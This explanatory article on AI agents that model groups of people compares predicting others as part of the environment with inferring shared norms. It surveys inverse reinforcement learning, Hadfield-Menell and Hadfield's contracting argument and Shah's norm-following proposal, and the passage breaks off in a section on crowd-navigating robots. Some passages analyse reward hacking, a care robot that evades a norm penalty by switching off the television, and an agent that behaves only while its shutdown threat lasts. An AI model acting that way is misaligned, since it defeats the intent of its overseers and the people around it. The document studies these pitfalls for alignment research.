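# Modelling Many People as an Environment or Inferring the Norms They Share

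## Two ways for an agent to treat a group of people

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions to pursue an objective. Much of the theory concerns a single agent that acts in a world of objects or serves one person. But delivery robots, self-driving cars and language models that post in online forums work among many people at once, and their designers need to take all of them into account. One way is to have the agent predict what people will do, much as it predicts where a rolling ball will stop, and plan around the predictions. Another is to have it infer the group's norms, which are shared rules about acceptable behaviour that members uphold by reacting to breaches, and penalise breaches in its own objective. A system can do both. The two approaches conflict only when the plan that looks best on the predictions would break a norm.

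*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a test environment for agents that join an unfamiliar community, begins with a new staff member in the common room of a care home. The staff member has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when the television channel may change and how people line up for snacks, none of which is written down. A care robot in the same room has to learn the same things. Suppose its task is to carry tea from the kitchen hatch to a resident at the window. The shortest path runs between the television and its viewers, but in this room nobody walks there while the set is on.

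### States, actions, predictions and rewards

A *state*, written s, describes everything relevant at one moment: where the robot, the residents and the staff are, whether the television is on, who has tea. An *action*, a, is something the robot can do in that state, such as taking a step, waiting or handing over the cup. The *environment model*, T(s′|s,a), gives the probability that the next state will be s′ if the robot takes action a in state s. If the robot steps forward on a dry floor with a half-full cup, T assigns a probability close to 1 to the state in which the robot has moved one step forward. If the cup is full, T also assigns some probability to a spill.

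The *reward function*, R, assigns a number to what happens. Suppose the designers award 20 points for delivering the tea and deduct one point per step. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and the robot looks for the policy with the highest expected total. If the path past the television takes 10 steps and the path around the back of the chairs takes 16, the totals are 10 and 4, so the robot walks past the television. States, actions, T and R make up a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of planning by one agent.

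### Learning what one person wants

Designers often cannot write down a reward function that captures what a person wants, so a robot might try to learn one by watching the person. Ng and Russell (2000) studied this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. *Inverse reinforcement learning* means finding the reward function behind someone's behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is the best available to that person. If the room held one resident, who walked past the biscuits to the window every afternoon, the robot might infer that she values the view more than the biscuits.

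The reward the robot infers might be wrong, because a large set of reward functions fits the same behaviour, a problem Ng and Russell called degeneracy. A reward of zero for everything, for example, fits any behaviour. They chose among the candidates with a heuristic, preferring rewards under which the observed policy beats its rivals by the widest margin. More footage of the same afternoons does not help, since even perfect information about behaviour does not determine the reward, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) note in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. They also found that, in a standard model where people choose with some randomness, watching someone with the same reward in sufficiently different environments determines the reward up to a constant. For the robot, this means also seeing the resident on days when the biscuits are by the window.

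In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) found two further flaws in the plan of watching a person, learning her reward and then maximising it. The first is that a robot that adopts her reward as its own will want coffee for itself. This is easy to repair by making the robot's fixed objective that *she* gets what she wants. The deeper flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning assumes she acts efficiently, as if she were alone. Someone who wants a robot's help will deliberately do inefficient things, such as explaining the steps or showing it where the spare coffee is.

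Their remedy is a game in which a human and a robot receive identical rewards. The reward depends on a parameter θ that stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ; the robot starts with a probability distribution over it and updates this as the human acts. In one of their examples, the human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. A human with θ = 0.52 barely prefers paperclips. If she acts as if alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started out considering every θ equally likely then concludes that θ is above one half and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If she had made one of each, her items would have been worth 1, and a robot that took the even split to mean she was nearly indifferent would have made 50 of each, worth 50. She would lose 0.04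 on her own items but gain 3.2 on the robot's, so behaving as the ideal demonstrator is the wrong choice for her.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is the natural starting point for an agent that serves one person, but its assumptions are narrow. In the Future of Life Institute interview *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), Hadfield-Menell, the 2016 paper's first author, described them as the simplest possible set, with fixed preferences and a fully observable world, and agreed that they do not model the real world accurately. He later said on the podcast AXRP that the game people actually face with AI involves several people and changing rewards. The 2016 paper suggests extending the model to a group of humans with competing objectives but does not develop the idea.

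### What a second person changes

When a second resident enters the room, the robot no longer has just one reward to serve. Each resident's behaviour also becomes harder to interpret, because what is best for one now depends on what the other does. The usual model is a *Markov game*, which keeps the states, gives each agent its own actions and reward function, and lets the next state depend on everyone's actions together.

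Suppose that two residents sit down to cards at three every day. The robot can infer that each would rather play than leave while the other is at the table, but not what either would do if the other stayed in bed. *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) illustrates this with the stag hunt, a textbook game in which two hunters each choose between a stag, which normally takes both of them to catch, and a hare. An observer sees both go for the stag. If that is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither hunter gains by switching alone, the observer can infer only that the stag is at least as good as the hare for each hunter *given that the other hunts the stag*. The other payoffs could be anything. The paper gives two reward tables that fit the observation. In one, the stag is better for a hunter whatever the partner does. In the other, a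 hunter can switch to the hare at no loss and leave the partner worse off. A robot that had to predict what happens when one hunter falls ill would make different predictions depending on which table it used. The ambiguity is therefore not only about what each person values, as it would be with a single person, but also about how the two would treat each other in situations that have not yet come up.

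### People as part of the environment

An agent can sidestep the residents' rewards altogether. If the robot has a prediction of how everyone else will act in each state, it can fold that prediction into its environment model:

T_robot(s′|s,a) = Σ_b π(b|s) · T(s′|s,a,b)

Here b is a combination of actions by all the other people, π(b|s) is the predicted probability of that combination, and the sum runs over all combinations. The result is a Markov decision process with one agent. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (Yang, Carroll and Dragan, 2022) describes this same reduction, in which the other people become part of the transition dynamics once their policies are given. In the television example, the viewers' movements and shouts become part of how the environment changes.

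Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, did this for a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score by delivering soup. They recorded about sixteen games between people for each kitchen layout and trained a model to copy what the players did in each situation. They then made this model part of the environment's dynamics and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an agent to score well alongside it. When tested with a second human model, built from held-back recordings, the agent did much better than agents that had trained only with copies of themselves. It mostly kept an advantage with real people, though a smaller one. A planning algorithm also did well when it had the exact model of its partner, but it could do much worse with an inaccurate model because the two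 cooks got stuck.

The weakness of treating people as a fixed pattern is that they respond to the robot. Residents who ignored it while it kept to the walls may act differently once it starts crossing the room. A richer version of the same approach therefore models each person as an agent with their own goals and uses those goals to predict what they will do. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2017) surveys many such methods, which predict other agents' actions, goals or beliefs. With a good model of this kind, a robot can work out that the card players will move their table if the robot keeps bumping into it, even though it has never seen them do so. In both versions, the robot uses its predictions to collect more of its own reward.

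### Norms as a cost

An agent that infers norms looks for the rules that the people in the room share. A *norm* is a rule, shared by a group, that sorts behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, and that members uphold by their reactions. A *sanction* is a reaction by others that penalises a violation. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell count mockery, criticism, exclusion from cooperation and ostracism as sanctions, alongside physical or material punishment. They stress that bystanders punish violations based on a shared classification of behaviour. If a resident who isn't even watching tells the robot off for blocking a viewer's view, that looks much more like a norm than if the viewer herself snaps at it, since she may just be annoyed.

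Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turn this into mathematics by treating a norm as a yes-or-no function. It takes in what an agent has done so far and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. If the robot is certain which norms hold, its reward becomes

R′ = R_task − Σ_n C_n · v_n

where v_n is 1 when the robot breaks norm n, and C_n is the *violation cost*, the amount it loses for doing so whether or not anyone sees. (Their full version also weights each cost by how likely the norm is to be real.) Nothing in the formula mentions what any particular resident wants. The norm against walking in front of the television applies to residents, nurses and the robot alike, which makes it a *shared constraint*. Some writers on AI safety have hoped, since 2018, that constraints of this sort might be easier to learn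 than human values and still rule out the worst behaviour.

A third option is to combine everyone's preferences into a single objective, such as a weighted sum of the residents' reward functions, and have the robot maximise it. This identifies the best outcome for the group under the chosen weights, whereas a norm determines what an individual may do, and the two can conflict. If six of ten residents would like the film on the other channel, a simple sum may favour switching over, while the house rule may be that whoever sat down first chooses. Even a perfect formula for combining preferences would not tell the robot whether it may walk past the television. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, argued in *Alignment is social*, her 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, that human societies align their members by getting behaviour to fit shared classifications of what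 is acceptable, not by giving them the same or average preferences. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) makes the related argument that the main methods for training language models on human judgements fit a model to individuals or to aggregates of individuals and miss the dynamics of groups.

### Predicting and permitting

A perfect environment model already contains the norms. If crossing in front of the television draws a rebuke half the time, and a rebuke makes the robot take four extra steps, a good T will reflect both facts. The robot can then work out that the direct path is worth 20 − 10 − 2 = 8 points, while the way round is worth 4. It therefore crosses, having correctly predicted the residents' disapproval and counted it as an expected loss of two points. If the residents have dozed off with the television on, T predicts no rebuke, and the direct path is worth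 10 again.

Adding a violation cost of 10 to R while leaving T unchanged lowers the value of the direct path to −2 when the viewers are awake and to 0 when they are asleep, so the robot goes round in both cases. The environment model predicts what will happen if the robot crosses, but improving that model cannot make the residents' rule binding on the robot. The rule has to enter the objective. *NormGym* builds in this separation. A forbidden move remains physically possible, and the function that produces the next state is the same whatever the norm. The norm affects only the sanctions and the newcomer's reward. Li and colleagues attach the penalty to the sanction, whereas Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attach it to the violation. The two are equivalent in *NormGym* because every violation draws a sanction, but they would differ if the residents were asleep and nobody sanctioned the violation.

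A purely predictive robot can still behave well. If a nurse reliably switched it off for crossing, it would choose to go round, because crossing would lose it the 20 points for the tea. But it would do so only while the threat of being switched off remained.

Following norms in turn depends on prediction, because a robot with the norms in its objective still needs the transition model T. Somebody may turn on the television while the robot is halfway across, so to avoid a violation it has to estimate how likely that is, how long the crossing takes and whether the people on the sofa will pull in their feet. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's agents plan with a model T_i(s′|s,a_i) of "the environment and other agents", which is the folded-in model of the previous approach. The norm follower therefore has everything the predictor has, plus a term for the norms in its objective.

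Observation can correct errors in T, but not errors in that term. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Hadfield-Menell said he would much rather get a system's physics wrong than its objective, because the system can observe what happens when it acts on the world. If the robot wrongly expects residents to step aside, it can learn otherwise from the first collision. If the designers left out the violation cost, scolding the robot will make T more accurate but won't add the cost. Norm inference lets observation help with part of this problem, because a robot can learn which rules people in the room enforce by watching them. The designers still have to decide whether the robot should count those rules as costs, and how large the costs should be.

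### What "easier to infer" can mean

Arguments for either approach often rest on the claim that one thing is easier to infer than another. "Easier" can mean that the inference needs less data or less computation, or that the evidence can determine the answer at all.

Modelling many people may take a lot of data because the number of joint actions multiplies with each person added. Ten residents with five possible actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, close to ten million. Freihaut and Ramponi's guarantee for recovering everyone's rewards requires a number of samples that grows with this product. That is an upper bound for one simple method, which samples all situations evenly, and it may be pessimistic. For the related problem of learning to *play* a Markov game well, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes algorithms whose data needs grow with the sum of the action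 counts, which here is 50. Copying behaviour without inferring rewards is simpler, though Yang and colleagues report that realistic models of people still tend to need vast amounts of human data. They reduce the amount by starting from a model of near-optimal play and using human recordings only to adjust it. Inferring norms has an advantage if the norms really are shared, because all ten residents then supply evidence about the same rule. But sanctions are often uninformative. Wynn and colleagues list silence, avoidance and exclusion among the common ones, and none of these identifies the rule a newcomer broke.

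The tasks rank differently by computational difficulty. Training a model to copy people is ordinary supervised learning. Working back from behaviour to payoffs can be intractable. Freihaut and Ramponi cite a result that the problem is NP-hard when the structure of the game is unknown, which means that no efficient method is known for the general case. Inferring norms is also computationally demanding. With 50 candidate rules there are 2⁵⁰ possible sets of rules, about a quadrillion, so Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan have to approximate. They reduce the computation by assuming that everyone follows the same norms, so their agents need not infer what each person believes the norms to be.

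The hardest of these questions is whether the evidence can settle the answer, because more data or faster computers may not help. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, such as a ranger who sets a patrol and a poacher. The leader only has to learn enough about the follower's reward to choose a good policy. Even so, they prove that in some games the leader cannot learn enough by watching the follower respond to one fixed policy, however long it watches. If the leader varies its policy and observes the responses, its shortfall shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of interactions, so halving it takes about four times as many. A care robot that always takes the same route is like the leader with one fixed policy. It could experiment, but it would be experimenting on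 frail people who did not ask for it, and an experiment to learn their norms may well violate them.

A plain predictive model does best on this count, at least in situations like those already seen, because its predictions can always be checked against the next state. Norms fall somewhere in between. If everyone walks round the wet patch by the door, they could be following a rule or just trying not to slip. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay suggests looking for behaviour that would serve people's self-interest but that they avoid, or that others punish. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) gives a similar test, which is to look for collective behaviour that individual desires do not explain. Both tests require some idea of what the individuals want, so norm inference does not entirely avoid the problem of private preferences.

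How much an inferred item constrains the robot is a separate question. One can test it by removing the item and checking whether the robot would have acted differently. The prediction that viewers will object is accurate, but if an objection subtracts only two points, the robot still takes the direct path. A correctly inferred norm can also fail to change what the robot does. If the robot infers the television rule without error but the designers set the violation cost at 3, the direct path is worth 5 points and the way round 4, so the robot walks in front of the television.

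## The 2018–2019 proposal that AI should infer and follow human norms

The care robot's designers can add a violation cost for the television rule only if they know the rule exists, and a care home has many rules that nobody would think to mention. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argued in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that designers will always leave such gaps, and that people who hire others have long faced the same problem. Economists call it the *principal–agent problem*, in which one person, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ. The ideal solution would be a *complete contingent contract*, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world, as a reward function is meant to do for a machine.

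### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

Complete contracts are routinely impossible to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties do not intend delivery during a hurricane or payment for rotten peas, but the agreement leaves out these exceptions. Some gaps arise because people cannot foresee every case. Reward designers can't either. OpenAI once rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and the system scored highly by circling the targets without finishing the race. Other gaps arise because working out a remote case takes more effort than it is worth, or because a term would depend on facts that no court could verify. Unverifiable terms correspond to rewards that no known technique can teach a machine. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate once they know more. Hadfield-Menell and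 Hadfield concluded that misspecified rewards are routine and largely unavoidable, even for good engineers.

Economists have remedies that adjust the reward itself. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that a strong incentive for something measurable can draw effort away from something that isn't. A school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can serve it better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to self-driving cars. It is easy to reward a car for arriving fast but hard to reward it for accommodating other drivers, so designers may do better to weaken the reward for speed. A weaker reward for speed still doesn't specify what accommodating other drivers involves. For that, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield turn from the economics of contracts to the law.

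### The vase

Their main example comes from *Concrete problems in AI safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across a room with no obstacles, but when it starts work, a vase of water stands in its path. The reward covers only boxes, so the robot ignores the vase. A person hired on the same terms, paid per box and told nothing about vases, would walk round it.

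Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the difference to an *implied term* in her contract, which law and custom supply. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or reputation, or just feel ashamed. Both sides know this when they sign, so a short contract is enough. The employer need not think of vases in advance, and the carrier can expect others to fill the gaps reasonably. For example, nobody will hold her to finishing the job if the employer locks her out.

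Adding a rule about vases, or a general instruction to disturb the surroundings as little as possible, would fail in several of the paper's variations on the story. The carrier may be able to meet a deadline only by knocking the vase over. The boxes may hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, so nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase may be sacred, and the patients themselves may believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want a machine that can work out how the community would judge an action in a new situation, and that gives negative weight to actions the community would condemn. They think writing one community's norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract.

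They offer no formula, but the idea fits the notation of violation costs. Let p(s,a) be the machine's estimate of the probability that the community would judge action a wrongful in state s:

R′ = R_task − C · p(s,a)

The robot doesn't need a separate rule for each room. Suppose that C is 20 and that the robot loses 3 points by going round the vase. In an ordinary room, p might be 0.9, so the robot would lose 18 points by knocking the vase over, and it goes round. With trauma patients waiting, p might be 0.05. Going straight through would then lose the robot only 1 point, so it does that instead.

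How the robot behaves when nobody is watching depends on whether p predicts punishment or what people would judge wrongful. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a carrier who avoids the vase if she concludes that the community will sanction breaking it, and otherwise carries straight on. Taken literally, she behaves like the predictive robot in the care home, which crosses in front of the television once the viewers are asleep. But they also doubt that fines and lost business would work on a machine, and look instead to guilt and shame, which people feel at a real *or imagined* public judgment. The machine's equivalent would be a penalty for any action it predicts people would judge wrongful, whether or not anyone sees it. Engineers who trained p only on punishments that actually happened could easily build the predictive robot by accident, because the data would show unseen violations going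 unpunished.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will need normative resources from outside the reward. The vase example supports this less firmly than it may seem to. If the vase belongs to the employer, a machine that had learned the employer's preferences would also go round it, and cooperative inverse reinforcement learning is designed to learn those preferences. Norms add something when the vase belongs to a neighbour and the employer would not mind seeing it smashed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also argue more generally that, where others have a view on a matter, a person's preferences about it already reflect how she expects them to react. They therefore regard such preferences as a product of the norms and not as something more basic. The paper contains no experiment or algorithm that would test this. It did help to start a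 line of criticism, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites it among the works that questioned whether alignment means matching an AI's utility function to human preferences.

### Learning what not to do

In January 2019, Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, turned the idea into a research direction in his post *Following human norms*. The post is part of *Value Learning*, a sequence about whether AI systems could learn what people value. Ambitious value learning tries to give an AI the correct utility function, a way of scoring outcomes that the AI could maximise without causing a catastrophe. A commenter under *What is narrow value learning?* restated Shah's definition of narrow value learning as learning to produce the desired behaviour in some domain.

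Shah argued that AI systems do not have to do exactly what people want, so long as they never fail so badly that people can no longer go on to build better ones. He divided the problem into learning what to do and learning what not to do. He said that ordinary AI research would keep making progress on the first, and that catastrophe happens when a system has not learned the second. Children also have to learn what not to do, such as littering, taking other people's things and saying certain things in public. If AI systems can learn this too, humans will stay in charge of where the future goes and use AI as a tool for better decisions and technologies. Anyone who still wants an AI that pursues human values across the galaxy unsupervised can work out those values later, after a period of reflection.

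Some methods already limited what a system may do. *Impact measures* penalise it for changing its surroundings too much, and *mild optimisation* keeps it from searching too hard for an extreme plan. Shah complained that researchers define these limits in advance instead of having the system learn them. One reader objected that newer impact measures depend on how the agent interacts with its environment. Shah conceded that the penalty can depend on properties of the world, but said he had mostly meant that the system does not learn the penalty.

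Shah saw two ways to begin learning norms. The first was to scale up narrow value learning. A system might infer from a clean carpet that people should not walk on it in muddy shoes, and from an unbroken vase that they should avoid knocking it over. Shah had co-written a paper that used a variant of inverse reinforcement learning to make such inferences. However, a clean carpet is equally consistent with one owner's personal preference and with a rule that every visitor would enforce.

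His other starting point was *ad hoc teamwork*, the problem of getting an agent to work with a team without prior coordination. Researchers had mostly studied it in set tasks such as playing soccer. Shah expected that in more realistic settings the agent would have to infer the norms of the group it joined, and he suggested treating AI safety itself as the問題 of how to drop an AI into a "team" of humans. This gave norms the beginnings of a formal problem, which he thought values still lacked. But ad hoc teamwork does not require an agent to learn norms. Carroll and colleagues' *Overcooked* agent cooperated with people it had never met by predicting what a typical partner would do, and its only objective was to deliver soup. An agent trained on a team score is penalized for breaking a norm only when doing so lowers the score.

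Shah argued that following norms is easier than ambitious value learning, but he did not claim that it is easier than other approaches such as *corrigibility*, which aims at systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that norms are necessary for alignment with human values, whereas Shah thought they were plausibly sufficient to avoid catastrophe and said outright that they would not by themselves produce an AI aligned with human values. Either view could be correct without the other. For instance, if corrigibility alone can prevent catastrophe, then avoiding catastrophe does not require norms, even if full alignment does.

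### Ways round a rule

A reader pointed out that the post combined three differences between norms and values. Norms mostly forbid actions, although some require them, such as helping an injured person in the street. Norms are also incomplete. They rule out some behaviour and leave the rest open, so no single policy is "norm-optimal". Finally, norms belong to groups. A driver may not care whether everyone keeps left or right but needs there to be a rule, and robots that drove on the other side would be a nuisance. The reader thought that researchers could study each difference separately. Shah agreed but was more hopeful about studying them together, because he thought they interact, especially the first two.

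The incompleteness causes a technical difficulty that Shah listed among the pitfalls. Most machine learning maximizes some number, and it is not obvious how to express "stay within the norms" that way. Penalizing violations is one answer, since it puts the norms into the number. But the system then searches for the highest total, including through plans that avoid the penalty without respecting what the norm protects. Shah warned that a sufficiently intelligent goal-directed system would probably find the *nearest unblocked strategy*, the permitted plan most similar to the forbidden one.

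The care robot can do this with very little intelligence. Suppose it has learned that nobody walks between the viewers and the television while the set is on, and that breaking this rule loses 10 points. Going around the viewers is worth 4 points. The robot could instead switch the set off as it arrives, which takes one extra step, and carry the tea straight across. If the viewers protest as much as they would have anyway, this plan is worth 20 − 11 − 2 = 7 points and doesn't count as a violation. The robot inferred a true rule and changed its behaviour because of it, but the viewers can no longer watch their programme.

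When a reader asked how pessimistic he was about this, Shah said it was too early to tell. He thought unblocked strategies were very likely if the norms were hardcoded and never changed. If the norms kept evolving it might be fine, but they would have to evolve as fast as the world does. That would be difficult, because AI develops much faster than norms usually form, as Baronchelli (2024) observes in *Shaping new norms for AI*. Gillian Hadfield has since argued, in her talk *Alignment is social*, that static documents such as constitutions are insufficient and that AI systems should adapt as a society's norms change. An adaptive system would pick up a new rule about touching the television soon after the residents began to enforce it, but it could not learn a rule that they had not yet had reason to adopt.

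Another reader worried that an AI could cause harm by following a norm with superhuman skill. For example, a norm might let people say whatever they like and encourage them to be interesting. This is harmless among humans because there is a limit to how interesting a person can be, but a powerful AI might find a sequence of words that effectively takes over the listener's brain. Shah agreed that this was a danger and treated it as a case where new technology requires norms to change quickly. However, people often change a norm only after they have seen what goes wrong, so the change would come too late to protect the first listeners.

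One reader proposed starting with written law and having the AI ask lawyers about unclear points. Shah agreed that this was a good place to start, but no more than that, because a literal reading fails in many edge cases. In the reader's own example, a robot stays out of a burning flat with someone inside because it may not enter private property uninvited. Even doing nothing can be a violation, as when a robot stands still in a doorway and nobody can get out. Arnold and Scheutz's *Understanding the spirit of a norm* treats the limits of literal reading as a general challenge for agents that learn norms, since rigid interpretation often misses a norm's spirit. Shah also agreed with a later comment that large, old or divided groups do not have one stable set of norms, so a system needs some model of where a group begins and ends before it can learn the group's rules.

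### Correct behaviour and common behaviour

Abram Demski's *Learning Normativity* (2020) set out a broader agenda. By *normativity* Demski means correct behaviour, roughly what people convey with the word "should". It includes grammar and good reasoning as well as rules that a group enforces with sanctions. Demski distinguishes learning normativity from value learning, arguing that norms result from complex negotiation between people and so need not maximise any set of values. The rule that whoever sat down first chooses the channel, for example, may be a compromise that nobody would consider the best outcome.

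Demski also distinguishes norm learning from imitation. People's behaviour is good evidence about norms, but people make mistakes, and a learner has to tell mistakes from correct behaviour. A child learning to speak hears slips and half-finished sentences and still acquires a sense of correct usage, whereas Demski describes GPT systems as learning to imitate human text, errors included. Suppose one resident in twenty forgets and walks in front of the television. An accurate environment model should predict those crossings at that rate. A robot that imitated the residents would cross one time in twenty, while a robot learning the norm would have to recognise the crossings as lapses. A robot could therefore get better at predicting behaviour without learning more about the norm.

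A learner needs other evidence to spot the lapses, and Demski regards all of it as fallible. Teachers make mistakes and dictionaries contain misspellings. Native speakers can usually recognise a wrong sentence but cannot fully state the rules of their grammar, and the rules they can state have exceptions. *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, a follow-up in the same series, extends the point to the objective itself. Designers mean it to indicate roughly where good things lie, but the machine treats it as an exact target. Demski proposes a system that treats every kind of feedback as uncertain, including feedback about how to interpret feedback, and that also lets people correct how it thinks. Adding a supervising layer does not solve this, because the new layer would itself go uncorrected.

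In a 2021 review written for a group with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, Jérémy objected to the central example, language, because it has no single correct usage. Journalists and novelists treat facts differently, and readers of different genres suspend disbelief over different things. This is a fair criticism of grammar as a model for all norms, but it barely weakens Shah's version, in which norms belong to particular groups from the start. It does mean that a learner has to find out whose norms apply before inferring what they are. Jérémy was also not satisfied with any of the suggested ways to end the regress of feedback about feedback, but accepted that a research agenda need not solve the problems it poses. Demski had tried one formal construction and judged that it fell short of the requirements.

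### Does human skill make the problem easy?

Shah thought norms were easier to learn than values, mainly because people do not know their own values, to the extent that they have any, but learn their society's norms fairly well. He called humans proof that norms can be learned. Learning them may still be hard for a machine that lacks whatever abilities people use to do it.

Shah had described such a problem a month earlier, in the Future of Life Institute interview *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah* (2018). If someone picks an apple over an orange, perhaps he likes apples, or perhaps he likes oranges and is bad at getting what he wants. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish the two, or establish anyone's goals, without assumptions about how people plan. Yet people infer one another's goals all the time. Shah explained that they use themselves as a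 model, asking what they would be after if they were acting that way. He added that they get worse at it across cultures, and that in his experience Americans often struggle to understand how Indians see family expectations. His own attempt to give an algorithm weaker assumptions about how people plan had produced results that he did not call great. He thought the problem was really hard for machines even though people manage it every day, and the same caution should apply to inferring norms.

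Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute the carrier's skill to a human cognitive architecture for reading and predicting a community's responses, and they want engineers to build a counterpart for AI. They cite experiments in which very young children spontaneously criticised someone for breaking the arbitrary rules of a game the children had just learned. Between the ages of two and three, children also come to understand that a rule can hold in one context and not in another.

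Psychologists disagree about where this ability comes from. Heyes (2023) describes researchers who believe that genetic evolution has specialised certain human mechanisms for processing social rules. If they are right, a child starts with a large advantage over a machine. Heyes instead thinks that people inherit only general-purpose processes and build the ones specific to norms in childhood, through social interaction. In that case, a machine could in principle learn the same skills, though it might need a great deal of interaction with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* notes that norms seem to exist in every culture but differ in what they prescribe, so on either account a learner has to work out their content from local evidence.

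Shah's actual comparison holds despite these doubts. People learn norms, which proves that it can be done, but there is no such proof for ambitious value learning because nobody has ever learned a utility function fit to steer the far future. He is also right that people can recognise many norms they follow, so they can check whether a system has learned them. But an agent that models the people around it as part of its environment does not need their deepest values either. It needs to predict what they will do next, which people also do every day. Human skill therefore gives no reason to expect norms to be easier to infer than a working model of the people who hold them.

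## Robots in crowds and cars in traffic

Engineers who build mobile robots and self-driving cars have long relied on models that predict what people will do next. Robots using such models have worked among the public since the late 1990s, when one called RHINO guided visitors round a museum in Bonn. The approach worked poorly when people stood close together.

### A robot that finds every path blocked

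Trautman and Krause (2010) described the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Suppose three people, each half a metre wide, walk side by side towards a robot in a corridor 3 metres wide. If they are evenly spaced, the remaining 1.5 metres is divided into four gaps of about 37 centimetres, two along the walls and two between the walkers. The robot needs 90 centimetres, including a safety margin on each side. If it predicts that each person will carry on in a straight line, it finds no gap that will be wide enough, so it stops.

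Many researchers blamed poor prediction. A common method projects each pedestrian forward at constant velocity, and the uncertainty grows with every time step. The region where each person might be soon covers the whole corridor. Several groups therefore built more accurate models of individual walkers or capped the uncertainty.

Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that this could not solve the problem in general. He assumes that the robot knows every pedestrian's future path exactly. The robot then looks for the route with the lowest total of length plus penalties for collisions with those fixed paths. Each extra pedestrian occupies more of the same floor, so the lowest total rises as the crowd grows, and uncertainty can only raise it further. In the corridor example, the robot freezes even though it knows exactly where the three people will walk.

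The robot in this argument knows exactly which paths people would take if they ignored it, but real pedestrians adjust. The three walkers can open a 90-centimetre gap along one wall by closing up until they are 20 centimetres from each other and from the opposite wall. None of them has to move sideways more than about half a metre. People get through crowds by making room for each other like this, and a robot that predicts each person separately does not account for it.

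Trautman considered two ways to put it in. The first predicts people's paths *given* the path the robot chooses, on the assumption that everyone will give way. He rejected this because it treats the robot as able to control the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and possibly dangerous. The second treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts all the paths together:

p(f_R, f_1, …, f_n | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f_1, …, f_n) · Π_i p(f_i | z_i)

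Here f_R is the robot's path, f_1 to f_n are the people's paths, and z stands for the measurements so far. The product on the right predicts each path separately, including the robot's. Multiplying by ψ lowers the probability of any combination of paths in which two come close at the same moment, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. For each pair at each moment, ψ includes the factor 1 − α·exp(−d²/2h²), where d is the distance between them, h sets the safety margin and α sets its strength. With α at 0.99 and h at half a metre, this factor is about 0.13 for a pair 25 centimetres apart and close to 1 for a pair 1.5 metres apart.

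In the corridor, the combination in which all four go straight on becomes very improbable because it ends in a collision. Combinations in which the walkers close up and the robot takes the gap remain plausible. The robot finds the most probable combination, takes the next step it would take in that combination, and repeats the calculation with new measurements. If somebody doesn't make room, the measurements eventually outweigh the assumption that this person will, and the robot goes round that person.

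Trautman, Ma and colleagues tested the method in a university cafeteria, where a robot had to cross 6 metres of floor during lunch. They collected 488 runs over about three months. At densities near one person per square metre, the best version of the joint model performed about as well as a person steering the robot by remote control. A planner that left out cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot in every run and probably influenced the crowd, though the team tried to keep conditions the same for every method. Diners barely noticed the first version of the robot, and people cannot make room for a robot they have not seen, so the team gave it the bulk of a human torso, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

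The joint model contains no rule about who should give way. It is still an environment model, improved so that its predictions of other people take the robot's own movements into account. The robot holds back only because the model assumes that people and the robot share the work of avoiding each other. If people stepped aside for robots nearly every time, a more accurate model would predict that. It would then resemble the version that Trautman rejected, and the robot's objective would not penalize pushing through.

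Some later designers hand-coded rules to make the robot more considerate. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) predicts where pedestrians will walk, marks out a zone where the robot might freeze *or be obtrusive*, and steers the robot around it. In difficult scenes, the robot froze over 80% less often than with earlier methods.

### A penalty for passing on the wrong side

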